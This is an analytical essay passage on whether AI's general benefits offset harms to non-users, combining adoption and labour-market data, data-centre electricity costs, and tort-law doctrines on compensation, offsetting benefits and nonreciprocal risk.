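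It is also unclear who counts as a user. Microsoft describes the measure as the share of people who used a generative AI product during the period, but Il Sole 24 Ore's *A livello globale, il 17,8% degli adulti in età lavorativa* (2026) says it covers people who use AI for at least 90 minutes a month. The definition matters for the United States, where Microsoft's latest figure is 33 per cent, the 21st highest in the world, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The survey behind the $172 billion estimate of users' gains implies that about 56 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using AI by March 2026. If the 90-minute rule explains the difference, roughly a third of working-age Americans use AI regularly, another quarter use it a little, and 44 per cent, or about 90 million people, not counting anyone over 64, don't use it at all.

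### How fast is access spreading?

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) describes a widening divide, with AI use growing more than twice as fast in the North as in the South. This counts against the objection that the figures above describe an early stage and that poorer countries will catch up, as they did with mobile phones.

That comparison is in percentage points. The gap between North and South grew from 9.8 points in the first half of 2025 to 12.6 points in June 2026. But relative to its starting level, use grew by 24 per cent in the South and 26 per cent in the North over that period, so the two have been growing at almost the same rate from very different starting points. The South also has about four fifths of the world's working-age people, so about two thirds of all AI users already live there. If use in the South keeps rising by about three points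 a year, it will reach the North's current level in four years.

Getting people online is the slower part. The ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, estimates that 6.3 billion people use the internet and 2 billion do not. In high-income countries 93 per cent of people use it, compared with 32 per cent in low-income ones. The number offline fell by only about 100 million in a year, and at that pace would take about twenty years to reach zero. Coverage is no longer the main obstacle, since 97 per cent of people live within reach of at least a 3G signal. Most of those offline could connect if they had a phone, the money and the skills. In the least developed countries, a basic mobile data plan costs 6.1 per cent of average income, three times what the UN treats as affordable.

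The gap in AI use between North and South is much smaller among people who are online and know how to use the internet. Microsoft's figures put 70 per cent of people in the North and 48 per cent in the South in this group. Dividing AI use in early 2026 by those shares gives a rate within the group of about 39 per cent in the North and 32 per cent in the South. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* therefore argues that poorer countries have most to gain from "small AI", meaning cheap tools for particular tasks in local languages.

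So the objector is probably right that AI will reach most people who are already online. But two billion people are not online, and promising them access in the 2040s is a poor answer to a complaint about risks that developers are creating now.

### Young people looking for a first job

The best-known evidence of a present cost concerns young American workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, a payroll company, covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, the number of 22-to-25-year-olds working in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11 per cent, while the number in the other three rose by about 10 per cent. If the exposed jobs had kept pace, there would now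 be 110 of these workers for every 100 in 2022, rather than 89, so their employment is 19 per cent lower than it would have been.

For every 100 workers of that age in November 2022, about 57 had exposed jobs and 43 had other jobs. By June 2026, the number in exposed jobs had fallen to about 51 and the number in other jobs had risen to about 47, so growth elsewhere replaced about four of the six lost jobs. The 19 per cent gap includes both the fall in exposed jobs and the growth they would have had if they had kept pace with other jobs.

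Workers over 25 show no comparable gap, and total employment has held up. Firms hired fewer young people but did not dismiss more of them. The falls were largest in jobs where people mostly use AI to do a task for them rather than to help them do it. Microsoft notes that the total number of American software developers rose by 8.5 per cent in 2025, to a record 2.2 million.

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, think remote work explains the fall in junior hiring better than AI does. New employees learn by sitting near experienced people, and managers find it harder to train and supervise somebody at home, so firms that went remote had a reason to prefer experienced staff. The jobs that people can do from home are largely the jobs that AI can help with. Lambert and Schindler used records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain,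 Canada and Australia. Taken separately, high exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the share of new hires going to junior workers by 2025. When they put both into the same calculation, the remote-work effect remained, but the AI effect shrank sharply and often could not be distinguished from chance.

Two other findings support them. Temple University (2026) reports that the economist Joshua Mask found that new workers in jobs suited to remote work were earning less than others, but found no consistent harm in jobs exposed to AI. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that the share of junior hires began to fall in early 2022, months before ChatGPT existed.

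Brynjolfsson and his co-authors tested the remote-work explanation on their payroll data. Before adjustment, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. After adjusting for remote work, the relative fall was still 15 points. The gap has also kept widening, from 15 per cent in July 2025 to 19 per cent in June 2026. Remote work does not easily explain this, because its level in America has been fairly steady since 2023.

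Another adjustment shrinks the difference more. When the researchers compared occupations with similar shares of college graduates, it fell from 18 points to 9. Adjusting for education, remote work and interest rates together left 8 points, which could be chance. The researchers reply that AI may affect jobs through education, since it is best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach. If so, adjusting for education would remove part of the real effect. The sample is also a problem. ADP's clients tend to be bigger firms, and in a large government survey covering 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs was about 2 points, compared with 13 in ADP's records for the same years. The researchers call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused them.

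Young people in these jobs have fared badly, at least at ADP's clients. AI may well be part of the cause, but nobody can yet say how large a part. If it is even a modest part, the people affected have lost far more than they gained as users. A graduate who spends one extra month looking for a job that pays $3,500 a month loses as much as the median user gains from AI in about 25 years.

Whether developers owe young workers anything is a separate question. Employers decided to hire fewer juniors, and the law does not usually make a business pay people who lose work to a cheaper way of doing it. Carmakers, for example, did not compensate blacksmiths. One reason is that the employer or its customers gain what the worker loses, whereas nobody gains from a broken arm. Young workers' losses are therefore good evidence that not everyone gains from AI, and a good reason to spend tax money on retraining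 or wage support, but a much weaker reason to hold developers liable.

### Electricity bills near data centres

AI runs in data centres that can use as much power as a city. If their demand raises electricity prices, every household in the region pays more, including those that have never used AI. This cost fits the benefit-burden principle better than a lost job does, because the people who pay it may have no connection with AI.

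The clearest evidence comes from PJM, which runs the power grid for about 67 million people in Washington, DC, and 13 states between New Jersey and Illinois. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power stations to promise to be available on days of high demand, and local utilities recover the cost through customers' bills. The price for the year from June 2025 was about nine times the previous year's. Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, calculated that without existing and planned data centres, the three auctions between July 2024 and December 2025 would have cost $23.1 billion less, a reduction of about half.

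That is $7.7 billion for each of the three years the auctions cover. If households pay two fifths of it, a rough guess from their share of electricity use, and the region has about 27 million households, each pays about $115 a year, or a little under $10 a month. The median user gains $11 a month from AI, so a typical user in the region might roughly break even, while a household that doesn't use AI loses the $10. This figure is on the high side for AI alone, because data centres also store photographs and stream films, and because some of the data centres counted don't exist yet. Some households also get part of the money back because their utility owns power stations that earn more.

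New demand doesn't always raise prices. Suppose a utility spends $100 million a year on its wires and power stations and sells a billion units of electricity, so it has to recover 10 cents a unit. If a data centre buys another 250 million units and the utility has capacity to spare, the cost falls to 8 cents a unit and everyone's bill falls. If the utility has to spend another $50 million a year to serve the data centre, the cost rises to 12 cents. Ryan Wiser and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (2025) found that between 2019 and 2024 prices tended to rise less in the states where demand grew fastest, which suggests that many utilities had capacity to spare. PJM's auctions are an example of what happens when spare capacity runs out.

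In February 2026 Anthropic promised to cover the full cost of the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centres, and to work with utilities and outside experts to estimate and cover any further rise in electricity prices that its demand causes. OpenAI and Microsoft had made similar promises the month before. These promises are voluntary, and estimates of how much one company's demand raised prices leave a lot of room for dispute. Anthropic's promise also applies only to data centres built for its own use. It said it was exploring further steps for space it rents in existing data centres, and it rents a great deal of computing from Amazon and Google.

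These promises are awkward for anyone who uses the public-benefit objection to defend developers. The companies agreed that the business causing the cost should pay it, when they could have told households to accept higher bills because AI benefits them too. They may have agreed only to calm the towns where they hoped to build, but the arrangement is workable. If a developer pays for the grid and then charges its customers slightly more, the people who use AI bear the cost, as they would under the wide reading of the principle.

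### Gains that reach people who never open a chatbot

The objector's best reply is that people can benefit from a technology without using it. Someone who has never flown can still eat fruit shipped by air. AI could lower the price of ordinary goods, speed up research or help a doctor catch a cancer early, and a count of users would not measure those gains.

People who don't use AI could gain a lot from lower prices, but economists have not yet measured how much AI has lowered the prices they pay. As a hypothetical example, if AI cut firms' costs by 1 per cent and firms passed all of the saving on to customers, a household that spends $30,000 a year would save $300. That is more than twice what the median user gets from using AI directly and well over the $115 on the electricity bill. However, firms that face little competition may keep the savings.

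AI has already benefited some people who may never use a chatbot. In 2025 the Indian government sent forecasts of the monsoon's arrival, made partly with AI weather models, to about 38 million farmers, who needed only a phone that could receive messages. In a trial published the same year, 71 patients with a fatal lung disease took either a placebo or a drug that the company Insilico Medicine had designed with AI. After twelve weeks, those on the highest dose breathed slightly better, while those on the placebo breathed slightly worse. But these gains came from specialised systems, and it isn't obvious that a company selling a general chatbot can cite benefits from elsewhere in the AI industry to offset the costs it imposes itself.

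Larger claims about non-users are mostly forecasts. The African Development Bank expects AI to add up to $1 trillion to Africa's output by 2035 if the technology spreads widely, according to Nairametrics' *Microsoft warns Africa risks becoming AI consumer, cites weak adoption* (2026). The article also mentions a World Bank finding that formal businesses in Nigeria already use AI about as much as American ones. But the World Bank measured use rather than gain, and most Nigerians work in informal businesses.

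AI can also harm people indirectly. *The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) models a town in which firms that replace staff with AI shrink the market for everyone else. In a simplified version with invented numbers, each service firm has a payroll of $100,000, its staff spend half their wages at local firms, and outsiders spend another $100,000 per firm. If every firm keeps its full staff, spending in the town is $150,000 per firm. If every firm replaces half its staff, each firm's remaining workers spend only $25,000 locally, and the total falls to $125,000 per firm.

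Now suppose that a fully staffed firm does better work and so earns an extra 36 cents, before wages, on every dollar the town spends. Keeping the extra staff costs $50,000. If the other firms also keep theirs, the town spends $150,000 and the firm earns an extra 0.36 × $150,000 = $54,000, so keeping the staff is more profitable. If the others have automated, the town spends only $125,000 and the firm earns an extra 0.36 × $125,000 = $45,000, so automating is more profitable. The town can therefore get stuck in the poorer of two states, even though the technology is the same in both. A café owner who has never used AI loses customers because fewer people work in the offices nearby.

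In a real town, wages would fall, which would make staff cheaper to keep. Banerjee and Wang show that the trap survives if the loss of workers' spending outweighs that saving. They also assume that the firms' owners and the AI supplier spend their extra income elsewhere, which is plausible for one town but much less so for a whole country. The argument is purely theoretical, and nobody has yet shown that a real town has fallen into the trap. Still, it shows that an objector can't assume AI's indirect effects on non-users are all gains.

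### Where small gains and real costs meet

The people who gain least from AI mostly live in poor countries, where nobody has measured much present cost. The best evidence of present costs is mostly from rich countries, where many of the people affected use AI. The clearest cases of people who bear a cost without using AI are households in places like the PJM region that pay more for power. If the region resembles the rest of the country, about 18 million adults under 65 there don't use AI, although some of them live with somebody who does. The households' loss is small, perhaps $10 a month each, and a developer could cover it.

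These households show that "nearly everyone benefits" is a guess when it includes non-users, because it depends on indirect gains that nobody has added up, though they don't show that most people lose. For the two billion people offline, the complaint rests almost entirely on future risk and on not having been asked about it.

| Group | Gain so far | Cost so far | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
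| People offline, about 2 billion | nothing from direct use; perhaps a little indirectly | none measured; a share of any catastrophic risk | good on numbers (ITU); almost none on indirect gains |
| People online in poorer countries who do not use AI | indirect only, such as better weather forecasts | none measured; the same share of risk | fair on use (Microsoft), weak for China |
| Americans aged 18 to 64 who do not use AI, about 90 million | any fall in prices, so far unmeasured | higher electricity bills in some regions | fair on numbers; poor on price effects |
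| Americans aged 22 to 25 in exposed jobs | same as other users, for those who use AI | fewer openings; employment 19 per cent behind other jobs | good on the gap within ADP's clients; the cause is in dispute |
| Households in the PJM region | about $11 a month for a typical user, nothing direct for a non-user | up to about $10 a month | good on auction costs; rough on each household's share |

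## Does a share in the general gain compensate a person who is harmed?

The repayment version of the objection is that what people gain from AI has already compensated them if it later injures them. Nineteenth-century judges argued over the same idea in relation to steam power, which was also new, dangerous and widely wanted.

### The boiler that landed next door

A steam boiler at the Saratoga Paper Company exploded and landed on the property of a neighbour, Harvey Losee, who sued the company and two men connected with it. The jury found that the company had been careless but the two men had not. Losee argued that the men should pay anyway, because the boiler had invaded his land. In *Losee v. Buchanan* (1873), a New York court disagreed. "We must have factories, machinery, dams, canals and railroads," Robert Earl wrote in the court's opinion. The court held that an owner who ran such things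 without carelessness was not responsible for accidental damage to a neighbour's property.

Earl thought the neighbour was compensated "by the general good, in which he shares", and by his right to put the same machines on his own land.

The ruling was narrower than those words suggest. Losee still had his verdict against the careless company. Earl also approved of an earlier case that made a canal company pay, without any proof of carelessness, after its blasting threw rocks against a house. He thought that case was different because the company's own act had thrown the rocks, whereas nobody had meant the boiler to move. So the builder whose flying stone broke a neighbour's arm would probably have had to pay in Earl's court too.

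The general good is a poor form of compensation because everyone gets it, including people who have suffered no injury. Suppose Losee and a man who lives a mile away both buy cheaper paper because of the mill, but a boiler has landed only on Losee's property. The cheap paper can't make up the difference between the two men, because both have it, and Losee would have had it even if the boiler had stayed where it was.

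Suppose a chatbot falsely tells people that a bookkeeper was convicted of theft, and she loses $6,000 of work. She also uses the chatbot and, like the median American user, gains about $137 a year from it. Another bookkeeper gains the same $137 and keeps all her clients. Even if the first bookkeeper's gain counted as compensation, she would need about 44 years to recover her loss. If the chatbot invents the same story about a plumber who has never used AI, his only gain is any reduction AI has made in the prices he pays.

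Earl's other form of compensation, the right to do the same thing yourself, has some value to a neighbour who might build a mill, but much less to a householder with no use for a steam boiler. The bookkeeper's legal freedom to train and release her own language model is worth nothing to her.

### If the winners can pay the losers, should they?

The English judge Baron Bramwell had already rejected this kind of reasoning in *Bamford v Turnley* (1862). A man had been burning bricks on his land, and the smoke made life unpleasant for his neighbour. One argument on the brickmaker's side was that brickmaking benefited the public. Bramwell replied that the public consists only of individuals, so a thing benefits the public only if their gains are larger than their losses. He suggested imagining that one person received all the gains and bore all the losses. If that person would gain overall, the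 gains are large enough to compensate everyone who loses, and they should be compensated.

His example was a railway whose trains set fire to a wood beside the line. If the company would not run the trains when the wood they burned was its own, running them does not benefit the public. If it would still run them, the fire is one of the expenses of running trains, and the company should pay the wood's owner.

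To illustrate the test, suppose that 900 of the 1,000 people in a town use an AI assistant. Each user gains $100 a year after paying for it, and the developer makes a profit of $30,000. The assistant also spreads false stories about ten local tradespeople who do not use it, and each of them loses $6,000 of work. The gains total $120,000 and the losses $60,000, so the town and the developer are together $60,000 better off, even though the ten tradespeople may have lost all their savings.

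Now suppose that the developer pays the ten in full and recovers the money by charging each user $66.67 more.

| | Nobody pays the ten | The developer pays and raises prices |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the 900 users | gains $100 | gains $33.33 |
| Developer | gains $30,000 | gains $30,000 |
| Each of the ten tradespeople | loses $6,000 | loses nothing |
| Each of the other 90 people | no change | no change |
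| Everyone together | gains $60,000 | gains $60,000 |

The payment doesn't change the total, because it only moves money from some people to others. But with the payment, every user still gains and nobody loses. If someone cites the $60,000 net benefit as a reason not to pay, Bramwell's answer is that it shows payment is affordable.

If each of the ten lost $15,000 instead, the losses would total $150,000, and the assistant would fail the test, however many people liked using it. The users and the developer could hand over their entire $120,000 in gains and still fall $30,000 short. At $10,000 each, the assistant would pass, but the users' $90,000 in gains would not cover the $100,000 in losses, so the developer would have to give up at least $10,000 of its profit.

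Economists have a similar test, but it usually doesn't require payment. Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939 that a change is an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they do. Bramwell wanted the winners to pay, and apart from fairness, there is a practical reason to agree with him. If nobody has to pay the tradespeople, the developer has no reason to find out whether each of them lost $6,000 or $15,000, so nobody may discover whether the assistant passes the test.

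Bramwell's railway can recover the cost of compensation through ticket prices, but many AI companies charge only some of their users. If the developer in the example could not raise its prices, compensating the ten would turn its profit of $30,000 into a loss of $30,000, and it would probably close a service that does more good than harm. If only 8.5 per cent of the town's users paid, as with ChatGPT, the developer would have to charge each of about 77 paying users about $780 more. None of them would pay that for a gain of $100, so the developer would have to start charging the other users, find the money in some other way, or shut down.

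### Sharing a benefit and sharing a risk

Bramwell allowed neighbours to do each other some harm without paying. He thought people should put up with their neighbours burning weeds and making noise during house repairs, because they do the same themselves. Fletcher (1972) built an account of accident law on a similar idea in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*.

Fletcher argues that people have a right to compensation for injuries from nonreciprocal risks, meaning risks greater in degree and different in kind from those they impose in return. Two pilots flying in the same area impose reciprocal risks, because either could hit the other. A pilot imposes a nonreciprocal risk on a homeowner below, because the plane could fall on the house and the homeowner poses no such risk to the pilot. Fletcher points out that American legal scholars drew the same line in their summary of the law, under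 which a plane's owner pays for damage on the ground even if nobody was careless, but pays for a collision in the air only if somebody was.

When people impose equal risks on each other, it makes little difference whether the person who causes an accident has to pay. Suppose two pilots each have a one-in-1,000 chance every year of doing $500,000 of damage to the other's plane. Each can expect to lose $500 a year, either from damage to his own plane if neither has to pay, or from paying for damage to the other's if both do. Fletcher therefore sees no point in strict liability between them.

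A shared benefit does not have this effect. In the town, ten people in 1,000 each lose $6,000, so a person who doesn't know whether the assistant will accuse them faces an average loss of $60. That person imposes no similar risk on the developer. The person exposed bears that $60 unless the developer has to pay, even if everyone in the town gains equally from the assistant. Similarly, homeowners under a flight path eat food that came by air and take holidays by plane, but the owner of a plane that hits a house still has to pay.

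Earl's opinion in *Losee v. Buchanan* combines the neighbour's right to install a boiler with his share in the general good. The right to install a boiler matters because it lets neighbours impose similar risks on each other, and it would have some force in a street full of mills. George Fletcher makes a similar point about *Rylands v. Fletcher*, the English case that Earl refused to follow, in which a new reservoir flooded a neighbour's coal mine and the reservoir's owner had to pay. Fletcher thinks the mine owner would have lost if the reservoir had been in textile country, among many other mills, dams and reservoirs. A share in the general good, however, does not let the neighbour impose a similar risk on anybody else.

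The plumber who doesn't use AI has the clearest claim under Fletcher's principle, since he imposes no AI risk on anyone. The bookkeeper's case is a little harder because, if she uses the chatbot to write about other people, she may help to spread false stories too. Users might then owe each other some tolerance, as drivers do. That would be a reason for users not to sue one another, but it would not make the risk she imposes on the developer equal to the risk the developer imposes on her.

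The principle has a weakness, as Fletcher admits, because somebody has to decide which risks count as the same kind. He thinks a dog and a neighbour's cat probably offset each other, but he is less sure about a car and a bicycle, or about baseball in the street and quail hunting in the woods. A developer could argue that everyone uses dangerous machines of some sort, and that a plumber's van is a greater threat to the developer's staff than its chatbot is to the plumber. A court would have to judge whether vans and chatbots belong together, without a formula. The developer's argument is least convincing for the largest risks, because nothing an ordinary person does risks a worldwide catastrophe.

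Fletcher contrasts his principle with the view that accident victims must bear the cost of any risk whose benefits to society exceed its costs. He gives the example of streetcars that occasionally jumped the tracks. Better rails would have meant much higher fares, so a court that weighed costs against benefits would leave the injured with their losses. Fletcher asks why streetcar passengers should prosper at the expense of innocent victims. He thinks society may need some people to run more risk than others, and can allow the activity to continue as long as the victims are compensated. If paying them would do too much economic damage, he would subsidise the company or compensate the victims from public funds. Public funding is also an answer to the problem of free chatbots, although taxpayers would then pay for harm that a private company did.

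Even on Fletcher's view, some victims would get nothing. He thinks a person can have an excuse for creating an unequal risk, such as having had no way of knowing about it. In a Utah case, blasting frightened the mother mink on a nearby farm, and they killed 230 of their young. The court decided that the blasters could not have anticipated this and did not have to pay. A developer might have a similar excuse for an unforeseeable accident, but not for false stories about real people, which chatbots are well known to produce.

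### When courts subtract a benefit from damages

When a court decides that someone must pay for an injury, it may also have to decide whether a benefit to the injured person reduces the amount. American judges commonly consult section 920 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts. Under that section, a court subtracts a benefit if the wrongful conduct produced it and it was a special benefit to the same interest that the conduct harmed, but only as far as is fair. *Offsetting Benefits* (Porat and Posner, 2014) quotes the rule and collects the cases.

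Suppose a surgeon has permission only to examine a patient's ear but operates on it, and the operation hurts but saves the patient from worse pain later. The court can take the avoided pain into account when it sets damages. Suppose instead that a man wrongly locks somebody up for two weeks, and the prisoner then sells his story to the newspapers. The court will not reduce the prisoner's damages for pain and humiliation, because the money benefits a different interest. The Restatement's reason is that a wrongdoer should not be able to force a benefit on somebody and then take credit for it.

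An exception applies when the harm and the benefit are both financial. For example, if a surgeon loses income after somebody falsely accuses him of belonging to a secret society, but the scandal also draws crowds to his lectures, the lecture fees count against the lost income. Porat and Posner say it is unclear how far this exception goes.

A similar distinction applies when a government takes land. Suppose a city takes a $50,000 strip of a farm to build a road. The rest of the farm rises in value by $20,000 because it now fronts the road, and by another $5,000 because the whole district is easier to reach, which raises the value of every other property there by the same amount. The city can subtract the $20,000, a special benefit, from the farmer's compensation, but not the $5,000, a general benefit, so she receives $30,000. If the city could subtract the $5,000 too, she would in effect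 pay for an improvement that her neighbours got free.

The general good in *Losee v. Buchanan* is a general benefit in this sense, so a court would not subtract it from damages under either rule. Earl did not have to decide whether to subtract it, because he used the general good to explain why the two men owed no damages.

If a court held a developer liable to the bookkeeper, the developer might argue that her chatbot saves her time, a financial benefit that should offset her financial loss. That argument would probably fail because the wrongful conduct was publishing a false story about her, which did not save her any time. She would have had a useful chatbot without the story. If a newspaper paid her for an interview about the scandal, the court could subtract the fee from her lost earnings, as it could with the surgeon's lectures. The plumber has only a general benefit, if he has any,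 so there is nothing to subtract.

A developer would have a better case if its system had both harmed and helped the same patient. In *Guenther v. Novartis* (2013), a woman took a drug to prevent bone fractures, and it damaged her jaw and teeth. The court allowed the company to subtract the drug's benefit to her from the damages. If a medical AI gave a patient harmful advice about one part of a treatment but the rest of its advice helped her, its developer might get a similar reduction. The reduction would depend on how the system helped her, not on AI's benefits to people in general.

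### Should courts subtract more?

Porat and Posner think courts sometimes subtract too little from damages for benefits. They start from an accident's cost to society as a whole. Suppose a driver is rushing a passenger with a heart attack to hospital and injures a pedestrian. The pedestrian loses 100 and the passenger gains 80, so society loses only 20. If the driver has to pay 100 and gets no credit for the 80, drivers will be too reluctant to take dying people to hospital.

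This reflects a difference in how courts treat harm and help. Cooter and Porat (2019), in *Torts and Restitution*, point out that people usually have to pay for the harm they wrongfully do to others, but usually can't collect payment for benefits they give without being asked. There is good reason not to require payment for such benefits, since a painter who could paint a stranger's house and then send a bill would have little reason to ask first. But the difference adds to Ramakrishnan's worry about benefits that reach people who never buy from a developer, because the developer can't collect payment for those benefits but can still be sued for harm.

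Porat and Posner propose two solutions, both meant to compensate the pedestrian fully rather than leave them with only the general good. In the first, the driver pays the full 100 and then claims 80 from the passenger. In the second, the driver pays 20 and the pedestrian claims 80 from the passenger. The price rise in the town works like the first solution, since the developer pays the tradespeople and then collects from the people who benefited. A company that can charge its customers therefore has much less need for a reduction than one whose benefits go mostly to strangers.

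Porat and Posner's second solution can fail because a victim can't realistically sue thousands of people who each gained a little. They accept that victims may then not be fully compensated, and they think this is tolerable in some cases of fraud against investors, who usually own many shares and lose little on any one of them. But a plumber has only one reputation, and losing it may cost him his whole income.

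They also say a court should subtract a benefit only if two conditions are met. The first is that the benefit must be a gain to society, not just a transfer from one person to another. If the bookkeeper's chatbot helped her win a client from a rival, her gain is the rival's loss. Part of what users say they would want in return for giving up AI may reflect gains of this kind.

The second condition is that the wrongful conduct must have made the benefit more likely. Suppose a careless driver hits a woman who is on her way to the airport, and the plane she misses crashes. The accident saved her life, but courts will not reduce her damages. Porat and Posner explain that road accidents don't generally save people from plane crashes, since an accident is just as likely to make somebody miss a safe flight and catch a doomed one.

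The second condition is a serious obstacle for AI developers. Suppose a developer releases a model without a filter that would have stopped the false stories but taken another month to build. Users gained one extra month of the model from the carelessness, worth about $11 to the median user. They would have had the later benefits from the careful version too. Even the $11 is doubtful, because users could have used a rival's chatbot that month. Porat and Posner make the same point about the passenger, whose rescue doesn't count for much if an ambulance would have arrived in time.

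Even if both conditions hold, a court should ask whether subtracting the benefit would discourage victims from helping themselves, whether anyone can measure the benefit, and whether the benefit comes with another harm that the court isn't compensating. If an injured person works shorter hours, for instance, the extra free time should not count against her lost wages unless the court also compensates her for the distress of being unable to work. The benefit would be hardest to measure for the plumber, who gains only through lower prices, if at all.

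Their most damaging objection is that subtracting benefits can remove the incentive to choose the safer option. Suppose the driver can take the passenger to hospital by a busy road or a quiet one, equally fast. The busy road imposes an expected cost of $50 on pedestrians, and the quiet one imposes none. The ride is worth $80 to the passenger either way. If the driver can subtract that $80 from what he owes, he pays nothing on either road, so he has no reason to choose the quiet one.

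The same would happen in the town. Suppose a $5,000 accuracy check would prevent half of the false stories and so save the tradespeople $30,000. A developer that has to pay for all the harm will buy the check, because it saves $25,000 overall. A developer that can subtract its users' $90,000 of gains owes nothing either way, so it saves $5,000 by not buying the check. Every version of the repayment argument has this defect, and it gets worse as the product becomes more useful, because a larger benefit cancels the liability for a larger harm.

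Porat and Posner add that courts already consider benefits to other people when they decide whether somebody was careless. In one case, a loud noise from a telephone company's equipment hurt a customer's ear, but the court found no negligence because the equipment protected bystanders from electrocution. Under a negligence rule, a developer can likewise argue that its product's benefits justified the risk. If that argument fails, subtracting the same benefits from the damages gives the developer a second chance to use them. Porat and Posner want courts to take requests to reduce damages more seriously than they do, especially where money has simply gone to the wrong person. But Posner, summarising the paper on his website, says that problems of causation and measurement often justify the courts' general bias against reductions.

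### Gold from the air

The cases so far suggest that the general good fails as compensation because it is small, hard to measure and available to everyone. An example from philosophy avoids most of those defects. In it, gold dropped from the air injures someone. The example comes from the debate about lawsuits in which children, usually disabled from birth, seek damages for the burdens of having been created. Shiffrin's (1999) *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm* is mainly about these lawsuits.

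Suppose a man is given a gold bar worth $1 million, but the giver drops it on him and breaks his arm. The treatment costs $20,000, so apart from the pain, he is $980,000 better off. Does the giver owe him anything?

According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Seana Shiffrin, ‘Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm’*, a philosophy handout, people tend to think that someone is entitled to damages if and only if she has suffered harm. On that view, the man's claim depends on what counts as harm. He has no claim if harm means being worse off overall, but he has one if a broken arm is a harm regardless of any benefits that come with it.

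Whether the gold compensates the injured man depends on what we compare his situation with. He is much better off than if no gold had fallen, but his uninjured neighbours received the same gold, so he got nothing extra for losing the use of an arm. The comparison with his neighbours seems the better one if the giver could have lowered the gold gently. Porat and Posner's argument about the two roads supports it, because a giver who can count the gift against the medical bill has no reason to lower the gold gently.

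The first comparison is more persuasive when the benefit could not have come without the injury. The handout's example is a boy called Jimmy, who could not have been born without his painful condition. There was never a healthy Jimmy to compare him with, which is why lawsuits like his are so difficult. Developers may say that chatbots are similar, since nobody yet knows how to build one that never makes a false statement. But even if some false stories are unavoidable, the plumber doesn't have to pay for them, because the town's users could have the assistant while the tradespeople still had their $6,000.

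The gold was also worth more than the man with the broken arm lost, whereas the plumber lost $6,000 and gained almost nothing from the general good. If the man still has a reasonable claim for his medical bill, the plumber has a stronger one.

### What defenders of the ruling can answer

Defenders of *Losee v. Buchanan* can reply that Earl meant everyone, including Losee, was better off in a society where people could run machines without paying for every accident. They can say critics are wrong to read him as claiming that cheap paper repaid Losee for the explosion. Earl wrote that he gave up many of his natural rights by living in society, but got more than compensation because everyone else gave up the same rights. On this view, the rule itself compensates people, before any accident happens.

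The US Supreme Court accepted a modern form of the argument in *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). A historic preservation law stopped the owners of Grand Central Terminal from building on top of it, and they demanded compensation for a very large loss. The court refused, partly because the owners shared in the benefits that the law brought to the city. Porat and Posner think the owners got nothing because other people gained, and that the talk of shared benefits hides this. The legal scholar Hanoch Dagan, whose view their article also discusses, reads the decision more favorably. On his reading, the owners lose from this law but gain from many others over the years, and the gains may eventually balance the loss.

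The repayment version is strongest on Dagan's reading, and the town example shows how well it works. Suppose the 1,000 people live with 200 activities like the assistant, each of which gives a person $90 on average and costs ten people, chosen at random, $6,000 each. Over the years, the average person gains $18,000 and loses $12,000 in two accidents, ending up $6,000 ahead. But about one person in seven would have four or more accidents and end up behind. With 2,000 such activities, only a little over one in a hundred would end up behind.

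Over the long run, the gains make up for most people's losses if those losses are small, frequent and random. A person whose first accident is fatal or ruinous can't recover the loss through later gains. The losses also have to fall on the people who share in the gains. The plumber uses none of the 200 services, so he gains nothing from them and loses $12,000 on average.

If each activity paid its victims and raised its prices, the average person would still gain $30 from each of the 200 activities, or $6,000 in all, without the one-in-seven chance of a net loss. So the best argument for Earl's rule, which leaves losses with the victims, is the legal expense of compensating them. If lawyers, experts and courts cost as much as the victims received, compensating the ten tradespeople would take $120,000 instead of $60,000, using up everything the users and the developer gained. Workers' compensation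 laws reduced that expense by eliminating trials over fault.

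## Does it matter that non-users and foreigners did not choose the risk?

The plumber can also complain that nobody asked him about the risk. People usually think choice matters. A climber who falls and breaks her leg has little to complain about, because she could have chosen not to climb. If she lands on a man walking below the cliff and breaks his leg, he has a complaint against her, even if her climbing club maintains the path he was using.

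The reply from involuntary exposure applies the same reasoning to AI. People who open a chatbot have chosen the product and, arguably, some of its risks, but non-users, about four fifths of the world's working-age people, have chosen neither. So the objector has to show that the plumber gains from AI and also explain why a gain he never asked for should weaken his claim.

Choosing the product can already make a legal difference. OpenAI's 2025 US terms of use capped its liability to a user at $100 or what the user had paid for the service in the previous year, whichever was more. A court might refuse to enforce that cap, but the bookkeeper, who uses the chatbot, would have to argue about it, while the plumber never agreed to any terms.

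### Can people owe something for benefits they never asked for?

The objector can answer with the principle of fair play, which the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart proposed in 1955 and John Rawls developed in 1964. *The Principle of Fair Play* (Simmons 1979) sets out both versions. Hart argued that when people run a joint enterprise by rules that restrict what they can do, they have a right to the same restraint from others who benefit. Suppose a village agrees not to water its lawns in the evening, to keep up the water pressure. A man who waters his lawn anyway, knowing that his neighbours are holding back, treats them unfairly even if he never promised anything.

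Applied to AI, the argument is that society as a whole accepts some danger in return for better medicine and cheaper goods. The plumber enjoys the lower prices, so he should accept his share of the danger. If he takes the benefits and then demands payment when something goes wrong, he is like the man with the lawn.

Robert Nozick replies with an example, which Simmons quotes, about a public address system. Your neighbours find one and decide to use it to entertain the street, with each of the 365 adults running it for one day. You sometimes open your window and enjoy the music. After 138 days your turn comes. Nozick thinks you don't have to give up your day, because you might have preferred to keep it and have no music. He adds that nobody can push books into people's houses and then demand payment for them.

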